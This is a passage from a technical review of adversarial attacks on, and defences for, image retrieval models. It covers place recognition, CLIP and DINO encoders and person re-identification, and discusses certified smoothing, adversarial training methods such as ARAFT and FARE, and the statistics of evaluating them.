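An evaluator could adapt this test to retrieval by using a gallery of two embeddings. The positive would be the clean query's embedding, and the negative would be the embedding of a copy of the query altered at random within the budget. The clean query retrieves the positive and the altered copy retrieves the negative, so a successful attack must exist. This version may be too easy, because an attack only has to move the query's embedding slightly more than halfway to the negative. Placing the positive closer to the negative makes the test harder.

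### How many queries, and is the difference real?

Kira and colleagues report that a single 20-step attack on all 27,592 Nordland queries takes about 6.6 hours for one model and one budget, or 0.86 seconds per query. Their main attack has 100 steps and would take about 33 hours if the time grew in proportion to the number of steps. They instead attack 1,000 evenly spaced queries, so that the sample covers whole routes.

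A sample introduces uncertainty. If attacked R@1 is p on n independent queries, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For an R@1 of 25%, the margin of error is 2.7 points with 1,000 queries and 8.5 points with 100. Consecutive frames from one journey are often nearly identical, so 1,000 of them would contain less information than this formula assumes.

When two models are tested on the same queries, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing their margins of error. If the models were equally good, each query on which their results differ would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The p-value of the exact McNemar test is the probability that fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

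The table shows two invented comparisons with 1,000 queries each.

| Queries | Models rarely disagree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 395 | 305 |
| Only model A right | 5 | 95 |
| Only model B right | 15 | 105 |
| Both models wrong | 585 | 495 |
| R@1 of A and B | 40.0% and 41.0% | 40.0% and 41.0% |
| p-value | 0.04 | 0.52 |

Model B leads by one point in both comparisons. A 5–15 split would be unusual in 20 coin tosses, but a 95–105 split would be ordinary in 200.

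Kira and colleagues use this test to compare ARAFT with plain adversarial training. At 2/255 they make eight comparisons, across two models and four benchmarks. Even if the two defences were equally good, eight independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result. A simple correction divides the threshold by eight, to about 0.006. Two differences on BoQ still pass, with p-values of 0.004 and below 0.001. The two on SuperVLAD, with p-values of 0.016 and 0.018, pass only the uncorrected threshold, so they are weaker evidence.

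The test also does not account for variation between training runs. When Kira and colleagues repeated training with a different random seed, the validation score changed by up to 1.1 points. A difference of that size between two defences could disappear if the models were retrained, however many queries the evaluator attacks.

### Certified retrieval

A certificate covers every possible change up to a stated size, including changes that no attack has found. RetrievalGuard, the method of Wu and colleagues, obtains one by averaging. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and uses the mean of their embeddings:

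g(x) = average of h(x + z), with z drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Here h is the original network and g is the smoothed one. Two images that differ slightly have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their averages can't be far apart. If the original embeddings have length one and the overall size of the change is r, then

embedding shift ≤ 2 × ( 2Φ(r / 2σ) − 1 ),

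where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. Wu and colleagues combine this limit with the half-gap condition. The first result is certain to stay correct for any change smaller than

r = 2σ × Φ⁻¹( 1/2 + gap/8 ).

The certified R@1 at a given attack size is the share of all queries that are correct and whose r is larger than that size. It is a lower bound on R@1 under any attack of that size. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed network, and the gap must also be computed from smoothed embeddings.

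Computing the exact average is impossible, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and subtract a safety correction from the measured gap. For an embedding of 128 numbers and 99% confidence, their formula gives a correction of 0.068. If the lamp photograph had a measured gap of 0.30 after smoothing, the corrected gap would be 0.232. With σ = 1, the certified size would be 0.146 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

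That is only enough to cover an attacker who changes about 1,400 of the image's 150,528 values by one brightness level each. An attack at 1/255 can change all of them by one level, for an overall size of 1.52. Even with the largest possible gap, 2, the certified size is only 1.35 at σ = 1, the strongest noise in the experiments. RetrievalGuard at that setting therefore can't guarantee any result against the full 1/255 budget at this image size. Stronger noise would let the formula certify larger attacks, but it also lowers accuracy on unattacked images.

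The method is also slow. Smoothing one image took about three minutes on an Nvidia Tesla P40. The gallery needs smoothing as well, so the full SOP test set of 60,502 images would take about 126 days on one P40. Using 10,000 copies would be faster, but the correction would grow to 0.215. With that many copies, Wu and colleagues had to reject 14% of otherwise correct queries because the corrected gap was no longer positive, compared with about 4% at 100,000 copies.

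### Later certificates

The computation needed for sampling is still a problem for larger models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. *LipSim* (2023) avoids sampling by using a network designed so that the embedding can't move farther than the overall size of the pixel change. The certified size is then half the gap, so a LipSim gap of 0.30 would certify 0.15. This restriction seems to reduce accuracy. In examples from a gallery of 15,000 photographs, Croce and colleagues found that LipSim sometimes returned unsuitable neighbours even for clean queries. Under an attack at 4/255, far beyond what a gap of 0.30 would certify, an adversarially trained CLIP model still returned sensible neighbours, but LipSim didn't.

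Other certificates guarantee different results. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) concerns perceptual hashes, short codes that let a service recognise copies of a known image. Its certificate guarantees that a matching query stays a match, as copy detection requires, but doesn't guarantee the order of a ranked list. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) defines robustness as the largest change that leaves the whole set of K nearest images the same, which is a stricter condition than preserving R@1. The formula requires a limit on how fast the network's output can change, which is hard to establish for an ordinary deep network.

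Xia and colleagues apply smoothing to current encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. They leave the encoder unchanged and add one small network that removes noise from the image and another that refines the embedding. The certificate is a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the clean embedding and the smoothed embedding of the attacked image. For CLIP, with σ = 0.5 and a change of size 0.25, the bound was above 0.5 for 94.3% of images, compared with 2.6% without the added networks.

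A similarity of 0.5 is too low to protect most searches, since it allows the embedding to move by a distance of 1.00. Xia and colleagues therefore also derive the similarity that keeps the first result in place. If the query has similarity a with the first result and b with a rival, and those two have similarity c with each other, the attacked embedding must keep a similarity to the clean one above

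√( 1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − c)) ).

They use this for image queries in a gallery of texts, but the geometry is the same for a gallery of images. For the lamp photograph, a is 0.875 and b is 0.68. If the positive and the negative are 0.80 apart, c is also 0.68 and the required similarity is 0.970. The 94.3% figure is therefore not a certified R@1.

The experiments also show that a certificate and an attack can together leave much uncertainty about robustness. For changes of size 0.5, the certificate guaranteed that the similarity would stay above 0.5 for 37.2% of images with CLIP, while neither PGD nor APGD pushed any image below it. The true share of images that stay above 0.5 under all changes of that size could be anywhere from 37.2% to 100%.

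## How robust are current retrieval models, and what does robustness cost?

Current retrieval models have almost no robustness to white-box attacks unless they have been trained for it. Perturbation budgets of 1/255 to 4/255 are enough to reduce the accuracy of undefended place-recognition, CLIP and DINO models from good to nearly zero. Adversarial training recovers much of the loss but lowers accuracy on unmodified images. In the most thorough recent study, the drop was about 2 points of R@1 on one benchmark and more than 20 on another.

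### SuperVLAD and BoQ without a defence

Kira and colleagues attacked two place-recognition models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. Both are built on the same version of DINOv2 but differ in how they combine its output into one embedding. The four test sets are MSLS and Pitts30k, which contain street views, and SPED and Nordland, where the season or lighting often differs between query and gallery.

Clean R@1 averaged 84.2% for SuperVLAD and 87.9% for BoQ. Under 20 steps of PGD at 1/255, SuperVLAD scored 0.0% on every test set and BoQ at most 0.2%. At larger budgets, both scored 0.0%. Attacked R@1 is an upper bound on robust R@1, so a better attack could lower these scores by at most 0.2 percentage points.

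Both models score too low to tell which is less fragile. Lowering the attack budget wouldn't help much, because one brightness level is the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The embedding shift divided by half the gap might still distinguish the models, but the study doesn't report that ratio.

### How ARAFT trains a model

ARAFT starts from the released model and retrains the whole network. With f as the new network and f₀ as a frozen copy of the original, it minimises

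loss on clean images + rank loss + ‖f(q̃) − f₀(q)‖².

The first term is the loss that trained the original model. For the second, each training batch holds four pictures of each of 20 places. One picture serves as the query, and five steps of PGD attack it at up to 4/255. The rank loss then compares the attacked query with a positive and the five nearest negatives. It uses the soft rank, the smoothed version of an image's position in the list:

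rank loss = 4τ² × ln(1 + exp((soft rank − 1.5) / τ)), with τ = 0.05.

A positive with a soft rank of 1.1 costs almost nothing, one at 2 costs 0.10, and one at 3 costs 0.30.

This comparison uses the positive farthest from the query because a loss based on the nearest one drops to almost zero once that positive is safe, and most queries then contribute almost nothing to training. Protecting the nearest positive would be enough in principle, since R@1 needs only one positive in first place. Switching from the nearest to the farthest positive raised robustness on the validation data by 5.2 points. It also raised R@1 at 4/255 on all four test sets, but lowered clean R@1 by up to 2.5 points.

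The third term is the anchor, which pulls the attacked query's embedding towards the original model's embedding of the clean query. Suppose training kept every embedding, attacked or not, within a distance r of its original position. The distance between a query and a gallery image could then change by at most 2r, so the gap could shrink by at most 4r. The lamp photograph, with its gap of 0.30, would keep a correct first result if r were below 0.075. Training gives no such guarantee for new images, because it only lowers the average penalty on the training images.

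With a rank loss alone, training can rearrange the embeddings in any way that puts the positive first, even if this ruins the neighbourhoods the original model had learned. Kira and colleagues compared ARAFT with plain adversarial training, which uses the same attack but a simpler rank loss and no anchor. After three epochs, SuperVLAD's clean R@1 on the validation data fell by 9.5 points with plain training and by 2.2 with ARAFT.

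ARAFT raises the training budget gradually and stops if the neighbour-overlap check suggests collapse. Retraining only part of the network didn't work. Short trial runs with the first four or eight of DINOv2's blocks frozen reached a robustness score of at most 0.15, compared with 35.4 when every layer could change.

### Choosing a version under a fixed accuracy limit

Training produces several saved versions of a model, and the later ones are often more robust but less accurate. Kira and colleagues decided before any experiment that the version they chose could lose at most five points of clean R@1 on 2,000 validation queries from MSLS. Among the versions within that limit, they picked the one with the highest average R@1 under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. The table gives this average for three limits.

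| Allowed clean loss | SuperVLAD, plain | SuperVLAD, ARAFT | BoQ, plain | BoQ, ARAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 47.3 | 0 | 55.3 |
| 10 points | 21.7 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| No limit | 56.1 | 47.3 | 58.3 | 55.3 |

When the limit is a five-point loss, no version of plain adversarial training meets it, so the rule selects the original model, which has a robustness of zero. Plain training overtakes ARAFT once the limit reaches 14.3 points for SuperVLAD or 13.0 for BoQ. Fixing the limit in advance prevented the researchers from choosing a favourable value afterwards, but the same data favour plain training for a designer who can accept a 15-point loss.

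### Where the two defences cross

The next table averages R@1 over the four test sets, using the most robust version from each method.

| Model | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | Original | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SuperVLAD | Plain adversarial | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| SuperVLAD | ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| BoQ | Original | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BoQ | Plain adversarial | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
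| BoQ | ARAFT | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

ARAFT leads plain adversarial training by more than ten points on clean images, but the two methods are nearly level at 2/255, and plain training leads at 4/255. In each of the eight combinations of model and test set, ARAFT scores higher on clean images and at 1/255, while plain training scores higher at 4/255 and above. At 8/255, double the attack size used in training, R@1 ranges from 0.0% to 6.4% for ARAFT and from 0.4% to 31.0% for plain training.

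A study that tested only one attack budget could have found either method better, depending on the budget. Dividing R@1 under attack by clean R@1 would also mislead. At 2/255, SuperVLAD keeps 75% of its clean R@1 with plain training and 64% with ARAFT, even though the two methods have equal R@1 under attack and ARAFT has a much higher clean R@1.

### The cost on each test set

ARAFT reduces accuracy on unattacked queries by widely varying amounts, which the averages don't show. The table gives results for SuperVLAD. Its last two columns give the share of queries that would have to be under attack before ARAFT returned more correct first results overall than the original model.

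| Test set | Clean R@1, original → ARAFT | Clean loss | ARAFT at 2/255 | ARAFT at 4/255 | Break-even, 2/255 | Break-even, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 92.3 → 90.7 | 1.6 | 76.4 | 50.1 | 2% | 3% |
| MSLS | 68.9 → 59.4 | 9.4 | 38.0 | 14.8 | 20% | 39% |
| SPED | 90.0 → 68.9 | 21.1 | 45.1 | 22.4 | 32% | 48% |
| Nordland | 85.7 → 68.7 | 17.0 | 24.7 | 3.7 | 41% | 82% |

The break-even share follows from a simple average. If a share a of queries is under attack, overall R@1 is (1 − a) × clean R@1 + a × attacked R@1. The original model scores zero under attack, so the two models tie when

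a = clean loss / (clean loss + ARAFT's attacked R@1).

On Pitts30k, the defence improves overall R@1 if one query in 30 is attacked at 4/255. On Nordland, more than four in five queries would have to be attacked. These figures are rough, since the study measures clean R@1 on all queries and attacked R@1 on a sample. They also weight all mistakes equally. An attacker can wait until a wrong location would do the most damage, so a robot's designer might reasonably accept lower R@1 on clean queries even if attacks are rare.

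BoQ's losses are nearly the same: 2.5 points on Pitts30k, 9.4 on MSLS, 23.6 on SPED and 18.8 on Nordland. Plain adversarial training causes larger losses in every case, up to 41.0 points for BoQ on Nordland.

The clean loss stayed within the five-point limit on the validation data but not on the test sets. Even on MSLS, which has the same kind of pictures from other cities, the loss was almost twice as large. Kira and colleagues advise users to measure the clean loss on their own images. They also suggest applying the anchor to unlabelled pictures from the place where the system will run, since the anchor needs no labels, but they haven't tested this.

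Retraining alone causes some of ARAFT's loss in clean R@1. When Kira and colleagues retrained SuperVLAD on the same data without attacks, clean R@1 fell by 6.5 points on Nordland, 2.8 on MSLS and 1.8 on SPED. These drops account for more than a third of ARAFT's loss on Nordland but less than a tenth of its loss on SPED.

The low score under attack on Nordland may also overstate the danger. The dataset's images are consecutive frames from a journey, and a gallery frame counts as positive if it is within ten frames of the right one. A frame eleven places away counts as negative, even though it may look almost identical. An attack that ranks this frame first makes the query fail at R@1 but barely changes the robot's estimated position. Reporting the distance between the first result and the right frame would separate such cases from serious errors.

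### FARE and robust CLIP encoders

The anchor penalty in ARAFT comes from FARE, which trains on that penalty alone. FARE attacks each training image to make the penalty as large as possible, then adjusts the network to reduce it. It needs no labels, so it works on any image encoder. Croce and colleagues applied it to CLIP and DINO, using ImageNet photographs and a budget of 4/255. They compared it with TeCoA, which trains CLIP to match each attacked image with a text that names its class.

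In the retrieval test, a model must find other photographs of the landmark in the query. The two benchmarks, Revisited Oxford and Revisited Paris, have 70 queries each and galleries of about 5,000 and 6,300 images, respectively. The attack, ES, uses 100 steps of APGD at 4/255 to move the query's embedding as far as possible. The table gives mAP on the medium-difficulty version of each benchmark. ConvNeXt and ViT are types of network.

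| Encoder | Training | Oxford, clean → attacked | Paris, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | Original | 44.7 → 0.9 | 74.6 → 2.4 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | FARE | 42.2 → 33.4 | 64.1 → 58.6 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | TeCoA | 34.1 → 32.1 | 58.8 → 57.4 |
| CLIP, ViT | Original | 47.2 → 1.0 | 74.3 → 2.8 |
| CLIP, ViT | FARE | 37.0 → 29.2 | 59.7 → 55.9 |
| DINO, ViT | Original | 36.6 → 1.0 | 63.5 → 4.8 |
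| DINO, ViT | FARE | 33.0 → 30.6 | 57.5 → 54.0 |

FARE restores most of the accuracy lost under this attack but lowers clean mAP by 2.5 to 14.6 points. On the ConvNeXt network, TeCoA loses a smaller share of its accuracy under attack than FARE, but only because its clean mAP is lower. FARE still has the higher mAP after the attack.

The scores under attack probably overstate robustness, because ES maximises almost the same distance that FARE trains the network to keep small, and it ignores the gallery. The EST defence looked fairly robust under ES but much weaker under attacks designed to produce wrong answers, and the same could be true of FARE. The targeted attack on the content filter, at 8/255, lowered the FARE-trained CLIP model's accuracy by 17 points on unsafe images and 38 points on safe ones. The larger budget and different task prevent a direct comparison, but the result is a reason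 to run a targeted attack on the landmark benchmarks too.

### Does limiting the shift improve ordinary retrieval?

Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training made CLIP and DINO agree better with people about which of two images looks more like a third. This is unusual because robustness normally lowers clean accuracy. The results for CLIP with the ConvNeXt network show that the benefit doesn't extend to every kind of retrieval. All these results are for unmodified images.

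| Task | Original | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human judgements (NIGHTS) | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| Weapon filter, harmless images | 83.6 | 85.8 | 83.2 |
| Weapon filter, images of guns | 99.1 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| Landmark search, Paris, hard version (mAP) | 52.0 | 37.2 | 32.2 |

The weapon filter works like the content filter, with a pool of 1,000 labelled photographs. FARE changed the weapon filter's clean accuracy by only one or two percentage points, while accuracy on attacked images of guns rose from 9.9% to 92.4% at 8/255. But on the hard version of the Paris benchmark, FARE lowered mAP by more than a quarter.

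One possible reason is that the tasks need different amounts of detail. A rough idea of the content is enough to tell a rifle from a koala, but distinguishing two Parisian façades may depend on small features that training against pixel changes teaches the network to ignore. If so, a shop that needs to find the exact lamp should expect to lose more accuracy than one that needs to find any lamp.

The loss also appears when models retrieve captions for photographs. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that FARE lowers CLIP's clean R@1 on Flickr30k from 86.0% to 78.3%. FARE is meant to preserve the original model's embeddings, but it enforces this only on its training images. This could explain the drop, as well as ARAFT's losses on SPED and Nordland.

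### Matching pedestrians across cameras

Some defences are designed specifically for person re-identification. In *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from adversarial training. They also generate extra pictures of people who appear rarely in the training data, vary the strength of the attacks, and train the network so that a second network can't distinguish clean embeddings from attacked ones. They check each training step against people held out from it, because the system will have to recognise people who weren't in the training data.

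The evaluation uses three white-box attacks on the query, each with 16 steps. Self-Metric Attack (SMA) has the same goal as ES. Furthest-Negative Attack (FNA) moves the query away from pictures of the same person and towards the person farthest away in embedding space. Metric IFGSM is an older attack on distances. The table shows results at 8/255 for a ResNet50 network on Market-1501, a standard benchmark.

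| Training | Clean mAP | Clean R@1 | R@1 under FNA | R@1 under SMA | R@1 under IFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.5 | 92.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial training, earlier published result | 69.7 | 88.2 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.7 |
| Adversarial training, rerun for this study | 67.2 | 88.0 | 52.3 | 68.7 | 58.5 |
| New defence | 68.5 | 88.2 | 55.2 | 72.6 | 62.0 |

Under FNA, the new defence adds 37 points over the published baseline but only three over the baseline that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues trained themselves. Most of the apparent progress therefore comes from better settings for an existing method. Halving the batch size alone raised the rerun baseline to 55.9%, slightly above the new defence's score in the table, although the new defence also improved to 57.9% with the smaller batches. The researchers ran each experiment three times and reported the best run, so a three-point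 difference is uncertain.

On clean images, the defence lowered R@1 by less than four points but mAP by ten, so R@1 alone understates the loss. Most queries still return a correct image first, but the rest of the ranking gets worse, which matters when following a person across many cameras.

The defence reduces clean accuracy much more on two other benchmarks. Clean R@1 fell from 76.6% to 49.8% on MSMT17 and from 44.4% to 21.6% on CUHK03, and the defended models scored only 26.7% and 4.0% under FNA. Robustness also transferred poorly between camera networks. A model trained with the defence on DukeMTMC, another benchmark, scored 50.1% on clean Market-1501 queries, close to the undefended model's 53.5%, but only 21.9% under FNA.

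Like LTM, FNA targets a distant negative, so an attack that targets the nearest wrong person might lower these scores further. The study is recent evidence about a defence, but it provides little evidence about recent encoders because it uses ResNet50, which dates from 2015.

### Can preprocessing avoid the cost?

Retraining changes the model for every image, whereas preprocessing alters the query before it reaches the unchanged model. Belousov and colleagues mainly studied dithering, which reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. This disturbs the fine pattern an attack adds but keeps the content recognisable.

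With three levels per channel and a blur tuned for retrieval, DINOv2's clean mAP on Revisited Oxford was 85.7%, slightly higher than the 84.5% it reached without a defence. Its mAP under SIA, the strongest of the three attacks, was 77.3%. However, the attacker in this test didn't know about the dithering, whereas ARAFT and FARE faced attacks on the complete defended model. Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the dithering and passes gradients through it as if it had changed nothing, and they report that the defence remained effective. That is encouraging, but these gradients are only approximate, so an attack that doesn't use gradients would be a useful further test.

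Stronger preprocessing does worsen retrieval on clean images. Using an image generator to remove heavy added noise kept mAP between 58% and 67% under all three attacks, but lowered clean mAP to 62.0%.

### Missing measurements and untested models

None of the three studies of trained defences reports all three kinds of measurement.

| Study | Correct results under attack | Embedding shift | Change in the result list |
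|---|---|---|---|
| Kira and colleagues | R@1 | Not reported | Neighbour overlap on clean images only, as a check during training |
| Croce and colleagues, landmark search | mAP | Not reported, although the attack maximises it | Not reported |
| Zhou, Zhao and colleagues | R@1 and mAP | Not reported | Not reported |

The attack success rate is also missing, though for R@1 it could be estimated closely from the clean and attacked scores if both covered the same queries. The missing embedding shifts matter more. ARAFT and FARE are both designed to limit how far embeddings move, and without the shifts we can't tell whether their remaining failures come from embeddings that still move too far or from queries whose gaps were small to begin with. More robust training would address the first problem, while the second would require embeddings that separate similar images better.

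Even less is known about newer encoders. There seem to be no published white-box tests that limit the change to each pixel value and measure image-to-image search with DINOv3, SigLIP 2 or recent multimodal embedding models. The closest results use other tasks or limits. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* attacks DINOv3 but limits how many pixel values may change, and Xia and colleagues certify the similarity of SigLIP 2 embeddings but don't test a ranked list of images. Croce and colleagues trained a robust DINOv2 with FARE but tested it only against human similarity judgements.

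Belousov and colleagues attacked the first version of SigLIP, which is the encoder inside PaliGemma, a model that describes images. At 3/255, a standard score for PaliGemma's captions fell from 24.9 to 12.2 under PGD and to 5.8 under SIA. An undefended SigLIP 2 may well be just as fragile, since it belongs to the same family and every undefended encoder in these studies failed. It is harder to guess how much accuracy SigLIP 2 would lose in becoming robust, because the loss varied widely between test sets for a single model.
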